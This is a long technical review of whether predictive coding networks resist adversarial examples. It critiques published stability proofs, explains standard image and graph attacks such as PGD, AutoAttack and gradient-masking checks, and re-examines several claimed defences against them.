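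In an appendix, Mali and colleagues give a suitable definition of robustness to input changes, which requires that the output never change by more than a small constant K times the change in the input. They add that a stable network is less vulnerable to adversarial attacks. However, none of their theorems limits K for a trained PCN or shows that it is smaller than for a network trained with backpropagation. They also propose checking whether the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of input-output derivatives is below 1, but this check can't be applied to a CIFAR-10 classifier, because only square matrices have eigenvalues and the classifier has 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs.

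### The assumptions

The theorems require smooth activation functions, meaning ones whose first few derivatives change gradually. This rules out ReLU, one of the most common choices, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero. The sigmoid, tanh and TeLU are all allowed. TeLU is a smooth alternative to ReLU that Mali and colleagues use in their simulations. The restriction is fairly mild, since a network's designers can choose a smooth function.

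The assumption that the energy is zero at its minimum is a bigger problem. In the inference phase, it requires the output loss and the residual energy to reach zero at the same activities. In the one-unit network, the output loss is zero when the hidden activity is 2, and the residual energy is zero when it is 1. The network settles in between, at 1.5. Millidge and colleagues prove that the two parts pull the settled activities in opposite directions with equal strength, so neither part is normally at its own minimum. The assumption therefore fails whenever the network has yet to learn to fit the clamped target. The inference phase can still be stable, because if the settled state is the only minimum nearby, F minus its value at that state can serve as Lyapunov's quantity.

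For the weights, the assumption requires a network that fits every training example exactly. Large networks can come close to this, but they then usually have many solutions, which violates the requirement that the energy be positive everywhere except at W\*. The one-unit network, for example, has a curve of solutions. If something moves the weights along this curve, the error is still zero, so they stay where they were moved, like the marble on the table.

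The robustness theorem also assumes that the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, is positive semi-definite. This means the loss may be flat in some directions but may not curve downwards in any. The loss doesn't push the weights back along flat directions, so the exponential return has to come from the residual energy. Mali and colleagues assume that the gradient of the residual energy is at most K times the distance from W\* (this K is a separate constant). Their proof then treats the gradient as equal to K times the distance, but an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the gradient is nonzero. The theorem's remainder is also of the same order as the perturbation, so the inequality would still hold if the weights never came back.

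The comparison with backpropagation has a similar gap. Mali and colleagues describe the PCN's energy, F, as backpropagation's loss plus a positive residual term. But F starts equal to that loss and settling can only lower it, so the settled energy never exceeds the loss. The residual term also provides the whole learning signal for the weights into a hidden layer, rather than adding to an ordinary one, because with the activities fixed, those weights appear only in that term.

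Mali and colleagues argue that predictive coding converges faster because the residual term makes its gradient larger, but in the one-unit network its gradient is smaller than backpropagation's. Its components are 0.5 and 0.75, against 1 and 1 for backpropagation, so the energy falls at a rate of 0.81 while backpropagation's loss falls at a rate of 2. Predictive coding is also slower near a solution. At weights of 1.41 and 1.41, the curvature across the curve of solutions is 4 for the loss and 1.33 for the settled energy, so at equal learning rates backpropagation returns displaced weights to the curve three times as fast.

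Innocenti, Singh and Buckley (2023) prove this slowdown for the one-unit network in *Understanding Predictive Coding as an Adaptive Trust-Region Method*. They consider the flatter minimum that causes it a kind of robustness, whereas Mali and colleagues use "robustness" to mean a quick return to the minimum, which requires a steeper one.

In simulations by Mali and colleagues, predictive coding did converge faster than backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, it took 61 to 65 epochs on average to reach its best validation accuracy, compared with 70 to 74 for backpropagation. Accuracy was about the same, at 88.0% for predictive coding and 88.2% for backpropagation. Mali and colleagues measured accuracy, loss and convergence, but did not test adversarial attacks.

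### A stable but fragile classifier

Even a correct proof that training is stable would not show that the trained network is robust. Consider a linear classifier for 32 × 32 colour images that multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by its own weight and adds up the products. It labels the image "horse" if the total is positive and "ship" if it is negative. Suppose the training targets are the totals produced by a classifier of this kind whose weights are all 0.01 or −0.01. With enough varied images, the squared-error loss has a single minimum of zero at those weights and curves upwards in every direction. If the weights are displaced, further training returns them to the minimum exponentially, which is a strong form of stability.

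An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move every pixel in the direction that lowers the score. The total change is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. A horse image that scored 0.8 now scores −0.16, so the classifier labels it a ship.

The same classifier is very robust to random noise. If each pixel moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically shifts by only about 0.017. The abstract of the Mali paper claims robustness to "small random perturbations", and the formal definition requires only that the system stay close to its course with high probability. The probability that random noise won't change the horse's classification is extremely close to 1. The attack succeeds because it uses whichever of the 2^3072 possible patterns of ups and downs lowers the score the most.

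A faster return to the trained weights also does not mean that a classifier is less sensitive. The two-pixel network described earlier could fit its one training image with weights of 1 and 1 or with weights of 3 and −1, which make it twice as sensitive to an attack. If we add a second training image, (1, −1), the network learns weights of 1 and 1 when that image's target is 0, and 3 and −1 when it is 4. The curvature of the loss depends only on the images, so displaced weights return at the same rate in both cases.

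Changes to weights and changes to images are connected through the network's tolerance of such changes, not its ability to recover from them. If an attacker adds δ to an image x, the first layer receives the same signal as if the image had stayed the same and its weights had changed by W_1δxᵀ/‖x‖². For an image with pixel values around 0.5, a budget of 8/255 corresponds to a change of at most about 6% in the overall size of the first layer's weights. A network whose output barely moved under any such weight change would also resist the attack.

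The flatter minima that Innocenti and colleagues found don't make the network more robust to adversarial examples, because their result holds only while the target is clamped, as they point out, and in use there is no target. If the first weight of the one-unit network rises by 0.1 from 1.41, the output in use rises by 0.14, whichever method trained the network. The settled energy is lower than the ordinary loss because, with the target clamped, the hidden unit absorbs part of the error during settling.

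### Curvature and the choice of solution

A less direct argument is that predictive coding takes account of the curvature of the loss, so it might reach less sensitive solutions. Alonso, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference Learning*, show that predictive coding closely approximates implicit gradient descent when the weights change after every image. Ordinary gradient descent uses the gradient at the current weights, whereas the implicit version uses the gradient at the weights it is about to reach:

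- ordinary: W_new = W − β ∇loss(W)
- implicit: W_new = W − β ∇loss(W_new)

Here β is the learning rate. The implicit step is equivalent to choosing new weights that minimise the loss plus a penalty for moving far from the old ones. The current gradient is not enough to compute this step directly, because W_new appears on both sides of the equation. The inference phase approximates the step by finding activities that lower both the loss and the size of the weight change.

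For a single weight w with loss ½hw², where h is the curvature and β is the learning rate, an ordinary step multiplies w by 1 − βh and an implicit step divides it by 1 + βh. With h = 10 and β = 0.5, two ordinary steps take the weight from 1 to −4 and then to 16, while two implicit steps take it to 0.17 and then to 0.03.

The "stability" that Alonso and colleagues report is this tolerance of large learning rates. They trained fully connected networks for one pass through CIFAR-10, one image at a time. A version of predictive coding designed to match the implicit method scored between 33% and 38% at every learning rate tested from 0.01 to 100. A comparable version that used backpropagation's error signals scored 38% at a rate of 0.01 but only 13% at a rate of 1. This tolerance makes training easier to set up, but it doesn't show that the trained network is robust to changes in its input images.

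In a 2023 follow-up, Alonso and colleagues worked out how the implicit step uses curvature. For small learning rates, it is approximately

ΔW ≈ −(I + βH)⁻¹ β ∇loss(W),

where H is the Hessian and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. In a direction with curvature h, the formula divides the ordinary step by 1 + βh. At a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 100 makes the step 11 times smaller, while a curvature of 0.1 makes almost no difference. The derivation assumes a batch of one image and particular settings for the step sizes and for the weighting of each layer's error. With larger batches the approximation is looser, and the results were also worse. In the 2022 experiments, plain predictive coding beat plain backpropagation by 43.9% to 36.8% with single images but lost by 46.9% to 57.0% with batches of 64.

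Innocenti and colleagues reach a related conclusion by analyzing the inference phase. They interpret settling as a trust-region method, which looks for the best step within a limited distance. The curvature of the network's predictions sets that limit. In a later thesis, Innocenti calls this an approximate theory.

The trust-region theory predicts that predictive coding will escape faster from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. The one-unit network has a saddle where both weights are zero. When both weights are 0.1, backpropagation changes each by about 0.2η, where η is the learning rate. Predictive coding changes the first by 0.2η and the second by 0.59η, so it moves away from the saddle sooner. Innocenti and colleagues also trained chains of up to 10 layers with one unit per layer. Predictive coding was significantly faster than backpropagation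 with linear and tanh units but not with ReLU, and neither method could train a chain of 15 layers.

A method that reaches a solution faster does not necessarily reach a different one. In a linear classifier without hidden layers, ordinary gradient descent, implicit gradient descent and the formula above change the weights only by adding multiples of the training images. If they start from the same weights and fit the training data exactly, they all reach the same solution and are equally sensitive to attack. With hidden layers, the solutions can differ. Millidge and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a PCN converges to a point where the gradient of backpropagation's loss is zero, but they caution that it may not be the same minimum that backpropagation finds.

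The implicit method's stability could even reduce robustness. Ordinary gradient descent with learning rate β cannot settle in a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/β, because each step overshoots by more than the last. At a learning rate of 0.5, the limit is 4. The implicit method has no such limit and can settle in much sharper minima. Sharp minima are sensitive to changes in the weights, and a change to the image acts like a change to the first layer's weights, so the implicit method might produce a network that is easier to attack. Experiments would have to show whether it does.

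### Measuring sensitivity to the input

A direct test would compare the input sensitivity of trained networks. For each test image, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels measures how sensitive the margin is to each pixel. Under a maximum-norm budget of ε, an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, which can lower the margin by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values in that gradient. Dividing the margin by that sum therefore estimates the smallest budget that would change the network's answer.

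For the horse that scored 0.8, the estimate is 0.8/30.72, about 6.6/255, which is within the usual budget of 8/255. The gradient alone would be misleading, because multiplying every score by ten makes the gradient ten times larger without changing any answer. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier, but in a deep network the gradient can change within the budget, so only a strong attack can confirm a difference in robustness.

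The comparison should vary only the training method, use many random seeds, and match networks on clean accuracy. It should also include networks trained with backpropagation and an optimiser that uses curvature. If those networks became less sensitive by the same amount as the predictive coding networks, curvature would be the likely cause, and getting the benefit would not require replacing backpropagation.

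## What a strong attack requires

A classifier's true robust accuracy is its accuracy against the best possible attack within the perturbation budget. Nobody can check every altered version of a CIFAR-10 image, so experimenters run specific attacks and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. If an attack fools the classifier on 40 of 100 test images, the classifier's robust accuracy on those images is at most 60%, and a better attack might lower the measured figure to 10%. A published figure is therefore an upper bound unless it comes with a mathematical proof. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that one working attack refutes a defence, whereas its designers have to show that no attack can succeed.

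### Following the gradient

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights. The attacker can then use backpropagation to compute how the loss changes with each pixel value, as is done for each weight during training. This works however the network learned its weights, so training with a local rule does not protect a network from gradient attacks.

The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

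x_adv = x + ε sign(∇_x L(x, y)),

where x is the image, y is its correct label and L is the loss. No attack within the budget does better against a linear classifier like the horse-and-ship example in the previous section. In a deep network, though, the gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can miss. Suppose that raising a red value from 120 increases the loss until the value reaches 123, and lowers it after that. With a budget of 8, FGSM jumps straight to 128, where the loss may be lower than at the start.

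Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. With a step size of 1, PGD raises the red value to 123 and then hovers around it. If the loss had kept rising, PGD would have reached 128 after eight steps and stayed there. Testers usually run PGD from several random starting points within the budget and keep the most damaging result.

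Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. This was reasonable for the networks they tested, but it does not hold for every defence.

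### AutoAttack

PGD can fail to find adversarial examples even when a network isn't robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. The gradient of that loss shrinks as the network grows more confident, and computer arithmetic can round it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 would have this effect without changing any classifications. One CIFAR-10 model they tested had an accuracy of 81.3% on clean images, 79.7% under an attack using the cross-entropy loss, and 40.2% under their full set of attacks.

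Their remedy is a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. It takes the correct class's score minus the highest other score, divides this by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and reverses the sign. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that testers can't weaken it by tuning it badly:

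- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD starts with large steps and halves the step size when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on the scale-free loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB-T, which looks for the smallest change that would move the image into a chosen wrong class, again for nine classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes, queries the model up to 5,000 times, and keeps the changes that help.

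AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 non-random models from published papers, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of them. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network dropped only from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%.

The combination matters because most of the attacks fail badly on some models. Used alone, Square Attack overestimated one model's robust accuracy by about 70 points compared with the best attack, and Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss overestimated another's by 89. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence.

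### Attacks without gradients and attacks on random models

Square Attack is a query-based attack, so it needs only the model's outputs. RayS, another query-based attack, needs only the predicted label, not the scores. Query-based attacks are usually weaker than a good white-box attack, but they still work when gradients are useless.

A transfer attack generates adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. Szegedy and colleagues found that the same altered image often fools several networks. Transfer attacks are especially useful against a defence built around an existing classifier, because the attacker can generate altered images using the bare classifier and then test them on the defended one.

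Attacks on models that make random choices at test time need another adjustment. The same image can produce a different gradient on each run, so a single gradient may point the wrong way. Suppose a model picks one of two networks at random, and raising a pixel value changes the loss at a rate of +3 in one network and −1 in the other. Half of the time, an attack using a single gradient would lower the pixel, even though raising it increases the loss on average. To avoid this, expectation over transformation (EoT) averages the gradients from many runs before each step. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and found lower robust accuracies than reported for all nine randomised models they tested.

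### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a model look more robust than it is because the attack relies on misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can cause it: using an operation without a useful derivative, making random choices, or running so many computations in a row that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on one of these effects. Their attacks defeated six completely and the seventh partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences without masked gradients.

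For operations without a useful derivative, they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the model as usual, but replaces the operation with a similar, smoother one when computing the gradient. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10, the derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no gradient to follow. The rounded image is still close to the original, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged.

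Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masking:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than an iterative one | Many small steps should find at least as good an attack |
| An attack without gradients does better than a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has strictly more information |
| Some images survive an attack with no limit on the budget | The attacker could replace the whole image |
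| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none | A gradient attack should search much more efficiently |
| A much larger budget barely increases the attack's success | Every attack allowed before is still allowed |

A model that shows none of these signs may still have masked gradients, as Athalye and colleagues note.

### Why settling makes attacks harder

A strong attack is harder to build for predictive feedback networks and generative PCNs, because they update their activations repeatedly on each test image before giving an answer. The attacked pixels influence every update, and a correct gradient has to include all of that influence. Discriminative PCNs, which predict from the input towards the label, don't have this problem, because after training they give the same output as an ordinary forward pass.

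Consider a hidden unit z that receives a value x from a pixel and a fixed prediction p from a later layer. It settles to reduce ½(z − x)² + ½(z − p)². With a step size of 0.25, each step computes

z_new = 0.5z + 0.25x + 0.25p.

After many steps, z reaches the average of x and p, so raising x by 1 raises z by 0.5. An attacker who differentiates only the last step treats the previous value of z as fixed and gets 0.25 instead.

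PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so this error matters only if it flips the sign. That can happen because a pixel usually affects the output by several routes. Suppose the score for the correct class is z − 0.4x. Its true derivative with respect to x is 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1, but the shortcut gives 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15. The attacker would move the pixel the wrong way and conclude that the network was robust.

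Differentiating through every settling step avoids this error, but the gradient can easily vanish or explode, because for the attacker a network with 10 layers and 20 settling steps is like an ordinary network with about 200 layers. The attacker also has to store the activities at every step or recompute them.

In the example, an attacker could calculate the correct value of 0.5 directly from the settled state. This shortcut is reliable only if the network settles. Many networks stop after a fixed number of steps, and the attack then has to use the same number.

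### Nine adaptive defences, tested again

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine published defences that run an iterative computation on each test image. The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The perturbation budget was 8/255, except for the defence that corrects hidden activities, which was tested at 2/255. "Classifier alone" means the same classifier without the test-time computation.

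| What the defence does at test time | Claimed | Re-measured | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves features towards stable resting points | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Corrects hidden activities using reconstructions | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Changes the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Changes the image to raise confidence in the predicted class | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
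| Changes the image until altered copies get similar scores | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Makes the image look clean to a network trained with the classifier | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Makes the image look clean to a separately trained detector | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Restores structure that a network learned by comparing images | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

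Five of the defences used a classifier that was already robust. None of the five improved its robustness, and four of them reduced it. The remaining four defences added some robustness to classifiers that had little or none, but only the generative model added more than six points.

Of the nine defences, the one that corrects hidden activities is closest to a predictive feedback network. It reconstructs each layer's activity from a compressed version and adds corrections that reduce the reconstruction error. Its designers argued that an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defence, would be infeasible. Croce and colleagues repeated the original test, which attacked only the underlying classifier, and measured a robust accuracy of 34.5%. They then let the defence compute its corrections, held those fixed, and differentiated only the final pass through the network. A similarly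 crude approximation failed in the example above, but this one cut robust accuracy to 9.5%, and to 5.6% when used with Auto-PGD. Nobody can tell in advance which approximation will work, so testers should try several. For the defence that compares altered copies, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images.

The defence with stable resting points uses the same kind of Lyapunov stability that Mali and colleagues claim for PCNs. Its apparent gain came partly from a mistake in how it was tested. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails. Most attacks on a robust source classifier fail, so a transfer test that uses AutoAttack's output consists mostly of unaltered images. With those images, the defended model scored 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues instead transferred the most damaging image from every attempt, successful or not, the defended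 model scored 52.2%, slightly below the classifier alone.

They recommend starting with such transfer attacks and with query-based attacks, then attacking the defence through all of its steps, using BPDA where the gradient is unusable. An attack designed for the defence should beat a generic one, and if it doesn't, the attack is probably flawed. They also want researchers to weigh any gain against the extra computation, since the slowest defence made classification 518 times slower.

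### How a fragile model can pass AutoAttack

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built models whose accuracy stays high under AutoAttack but falls sharply under a simple adaptive attack. They placed a small denoising network in front of a classifier with frozen weights, then trained the denoiser adversarially for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. The denoiser hardly changes the image and is fully differentiable. It even has a skip connection, which normally helps gradients pass through.

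They also built randomised ensembles, which choose one of three models at random each time they process an image. The table shows percentage accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, using ResNet-18 classifiers with ordinary training. The last column shows accuracy under PGD when the attack leaves the denoiser out of its gradient computation.

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | PGD bypassing the denoiser |
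|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 91 | 0 | 1 | – |
| One classifier with a denoiser | 91 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Three classifiers, chosen at random | 92 | 2 | 76 | – |
| Three with denoisers, chosen at random | 91 | 89 | 74 | 3 |

The denoiser stops PGD by masking the gradient, but it doesn't stop Square Attack. Choosing a model at random stops Square Attack, because a better score may come from a different model rather than from the attack's last change, but it doesn't stop PGD. Combining the two defenses stops both attacks, although the model has almost no real robustness.

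The gap was widest when the classifiers were themselves adversarially trained with a small budget of 2/255. The ensemble then scored 90.8% under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, with Square Attack added. The adaptive attack generated adversarial examples against the classifiers without their denoisers and transferred them to the full ensemble, reducing accuracy to 18.2%. The 99% confidence intervals are only ±2.5 and ±3.6 points, respectively, despite the small sample.

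Randomness alone doesn't defeat AutoAttack. When Boytsov and colleagues tested random ensembles of three different architectures without denoisers, AutoAttack found robust accuracies slightly below the average of the individual models, as expected. The ensembles with denoisers defeated it because their gradients were also masked. Checking for one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs would have revealed the masking, because accuracy stayed above zero even when the attacker could change every pixel to any value. AutoAttack's standard version for randomised models is also an easier test because it leaves out FAB-T and Square Attack.

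### Oscillatory Predictive Learning as a test case

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* proposes Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), a recent method whose claims illustrate how to apply these standards. Its network consists of oscillators, units whose state is a direction on a circle. The oscillators start in random directions and pull on their neighbours for three steps in each of three blocks. The network first learns, without labels, to predict its representation of one altered copy of an image from its representation of another copy. It then learns to classify images. Both stages use backpropagation.

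The results on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255 and without adversarial training, are impressive at first sight:

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81 |
| AutoAttack for randomised models, 20 gradients averaged | 76.63 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 gradients averaged | 76.10 |
| Square Attack | 81.81 |
| PGD examples transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59 |

The transfer attack used no information about OPL's weights, yet it lowered accuracy six points more than AutoAttack did. The white-box figure of 76.63% is therefore not a lower bound on robust accuracy, as the paper acknowledges. It is also a warning sign of masking when an attack without access to the model's gradients beats a white-box attack.

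At most 70.59% of images would count as robust if each had to survive both attacks. The share could be as low as about 60% if the two attacks fooled entirely different images. The paper does not report this combined figure.

It offers some evidence against masking. Accuracy under PGD fell steadily from 79.80% with 10 steps to 76.10% with 100, and Square Attack did less damage than the white-box attacks. The PGD result is mildly reassuring, but it would be more reassuring if the experiment had also increased the budget. The Square Attack result is weak evidence when the model is randomised. Boytsov and colleagues tested a model that chose at random among three ordinary classifiers, and it kept 76% accuracy under Square Attack but only 2% under PGD.

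The paper also reports a version trained with fixed starting directions, which scored 76.81% under the same kind of evaluation, so randomness does not seem to be the source of the result. Researchers could get a clearer answer simply by running standard AutoAttack, with all four of its attacks, on this fixed version. They could also use it to generate transfer attacks on the random version. It is much better suited to this than a related ordinary network because it is nearly a copy of the target.

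The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and found that most of OPL's robust accuracy comes from its oscillators. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 0.31% robust accuracy without predictive pretraining and 0.17% with it. The oscillator network scored 64.98% without the pretraining and 76.63% with it.

Robustness is also very sensitive to the oscillators' design. When each oscillator's state had four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. The paper suggests that the two-dimensional version forces neighbours to agree, which prevents a perturbation from having an effect. The two-dimensional version may instead be harder to differentiate through. A stronger adaptive attack could distinguish between these explanations.

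### The result to beat

Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

minimise over the weights W: the average over training examples (x, y) of max L(x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all changes δ within the budget.

PGD supplies an approximate answer to the inner problem for each batch of images.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* lists RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The best result from adversarial training is by Bartoldson and colleagues, whose model reaches 73.71% accuracy under standard AutoAttack. A 2024 model by Amini and colleagues is listed at 75.28%. It uses MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training to make it more robust. OPL's 76.63% is higher than both, but it doesn't show that OPL is more robust, because it was measured with the easier version of AutoAttack. The transfer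 result is lower than both figures.

OPL used about 358 times less computation for training than Bartoldson and colleagues' model, so even a robust accuracy of 60% would be interesting if it held under stronger attacks. Similarly, a small PCN does not need to reach 74% to show that its learning rule helps. It only needs to be more robust than the same network trained by backpropagation in a fair comparison. To support the claim that predictive coding can replace adversarial training, however, a PCN would have to reach that level.

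### A checklist for robustness claims

- Does the study give the norm, the budget, the clean accuracy and the number of test images?
- If the network computes a forward pass at test time, did the researchers run the full standard AutoAttack?
- If it settles, did they differentiate through all the steps it uses, and try more than one approximation?
- If it makes random choices, did they average enough gradients, or test a version without randomness?
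- Did they add query-based attacks, and transfer attacks from the same classifier without its defence?
- Does an image have to survive every attack to count as robust?
- Does accuracy fall to zero as the budget grows?
- Does the baseline differ only in the feature under test, and does the study also compare its result with adversarial training?

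## Attacks on networks trained with local rules

The most direct test of whether predictive coding makes a classifier harder to fool is to train two identical networks, one with predictive coding and one with backpropagation, and run the same strong attack on both. Nobody seems to have published such a test of an image classifier with PGD or AutoAttack, though a little-known one may exist. The experiment would not be hard, since AutoAttack works unmodified on a discriminative predictive coding network, and the five-layer networks in the PCX benchmark are accurate enough for a fair comparison on CIFAR-10.

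The existing evidence comes from attacks transferred to a small PCN, attacks on networks that classify graphs instead of images, and attacks on networks trained with other local rules.

### Transferred attacks on a small PCN

*Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* (Ganjidoost and Orchard, 2024) is the closest attempt on images. It mainly uses a predictive coding network (PCN) to clean images for another classifier, but it also measures how well the PCN itself classifies attacked images. The PCN was trained on 6,000 MNIST digits and labelled 74.2% of the clean test images correctly. Two ordinary classifiers trained on all 60,000 digits scored 92.8% (fully connected) and 96.5% (convolutional).

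The attacks targeted the two ordinary classifiers. They included FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label. Ganjidoost and Orchard kept the altered images that fooled the targeted classifier and whose clean versions the PCN had labelled correctly. The PCN correctly labelled 70% of the kept images that fooled the fully connected network and 68% of those that fooled the convolutional one.

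The attacked classifiers scored 0% on these images by construction, and the attack never used the PCN's own weights or gradients. Any network with different weights would probably classify some of the images correctly, so part of the PCN's 70% may not come from predictive coding. The three-stage design lacks the natural control, which is to show the convolutional network the images that fooled the fully connected one. The PCN also misclassified about three in ten of the images it had originally labelled correctly, even though the attacks were designed for other networks.

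On CIFAR-10, the PCN labelled only 22.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 72.5% for the convolutional network. The PCN's accuracy is so close to the 10% expected from guessing that a robustness figure for it would mean very little.

There is also some reason to expect that a better test would find no difference in robustness. *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* trained convolutional networks with predictive coding and with backpropagation, using the same architecture and settings, and predictive coding's gradient stayed close to the true gradient throughout training. Networks trained this way with either rule should be about equally easy to attack.

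### Graph networks trained with predictive coding

In *Robust Graph Representation Learning via Predictive Coding*, Byiringiro, Salvatori and Lukasiewicz (2022) ran a much broader set of attacks, but on graph neural networks. These networks classify linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another. Each paper is a node with a list of features. Each layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbours, so a paper's predicted subject depends partly on the papers it is linked to.

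The baseline was a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common design that combines the neighbours' features with fixed weights and then applies a learned transformation. The predictive coding version (GPCN) has the same structure, but its activities settle before the weights change. In the general comparison, both had the same depth, width and number of parameters, and neither used dropout or batch normalisation, two common training aids. Clean accuracy was almost identical on three sets of papers, so lower clean accuracy can't explain a gain in robustness. Both networks scored 80.7% on CORA, while the GCN scored 67.1% on CiteSeer and 77.1% on PubMed, and the GPCN scored 67.3% and 76.2%.

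An attacker on a graph can add or remove links, or alter a node's features, and the budget is the number of edits. The first attack, Nettack, chooses edits that would make a surrogate model misclassify a particular node, then applies them to the real target. Byiringiro and colleagues attacked 1,000 nodes with one to five edits each, and summarised the results as

score = 1 × p_1 + 2 × p_2 + 3 × p_3 + 4 × p_4 + 5 × p_5,

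where p_q is the accuracy after q edits. A network that always kept the right answer would score 15.

| Dataset | GCN | Robust GCN, designed to resist attacks | GPCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 2.05 | 2.79 | 3.26 |
| CiteSeer | 1.98 | 2.02 | 2.73 |
| PubMed | 1.14 | 1.48 | 4.21 |

Dividing these scores by 15 gives weighted average accuracies. On CORA, the GCN averages 14% and the GPCN 22%. On PubMed, the GCN averages 8% and the GPCN 28%. The GPCN is clearly ahead, but the figures for the other two networks come from an earlier paper, so the networks in the table were not all trained in the same experiment.

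Attacks on features gave similar results. With 30 feature changes per node on CORA, the GCN misclassified around 70% of the attacked nodes and the GPCN less than 30%. This test covered 40 nodes per run, half of them chosen because the network's confidence in classifying them was especially high or low.

All of these edits came from a surrogate, and such edits work best on networks that resemble it. If the surrogate behaves more like a GCN than a GPCN, the GPCN gains an advantage that a better-informed attacker could remove. Byiringiro and colleagues also ran FGA, a version of FGSM that uses a gradient to choose which links to change. The table shows the percentage of attacked nodes that each network still classified correctly.

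| Links changed | CORA: GCN | CORA: GPCN | CiteSeer: GCN | CiteSeer: GPCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0 | 78.3 | 71.6 | 73.3 |
| 2 | 55.5 | 57.4 | 52.4 | 55.7 |
| 3 | 42.4 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| 4 | 34.2 | 34.4 | 32.8 | 37.8 |
| 5 | 26.9 | 27.3 | 27.1 | 31.5 |

On CORA, the GPCN's lead disappears from three edits onwards, although Byiringiro and colleagues describe it as strictly better here. On CiteSeer it leads by two to five points, but results varied between runs by three to nine points. Applying the Nettack score to the CORA results gives 5.82 for the GCN and 5.94 for the GPCN, a gain of 2%, compared with 59% under Nettack.

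They also tested poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the graph before training. The learning rule could matter more directly here because the network is trained on the corrupted data. With a quarter of CORA's links altered, the GPCN scored 54.3% and the GCN 44.2%, although the GPCN's result varied by about seven points between runs. The gain was around two points on PubMed and one on CiteSeer. A second design, the graph attention network, scored lower on CORA with predictive coding than without it, at 49.7% against 54.8%. The baseline figures for that design came from another paper, whose networks used dropout and batch normalisation, so this comparison, like the Nettack one, doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule.

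If the learning rule causes the improvement, more settling steps before each weight update might increase it. A GPCN with 36 settling steps was more robust than one with 12 under combined attacks on links and features, but the 12-step version tended to do better under indirect attacks, which alter only a node's neighbours.

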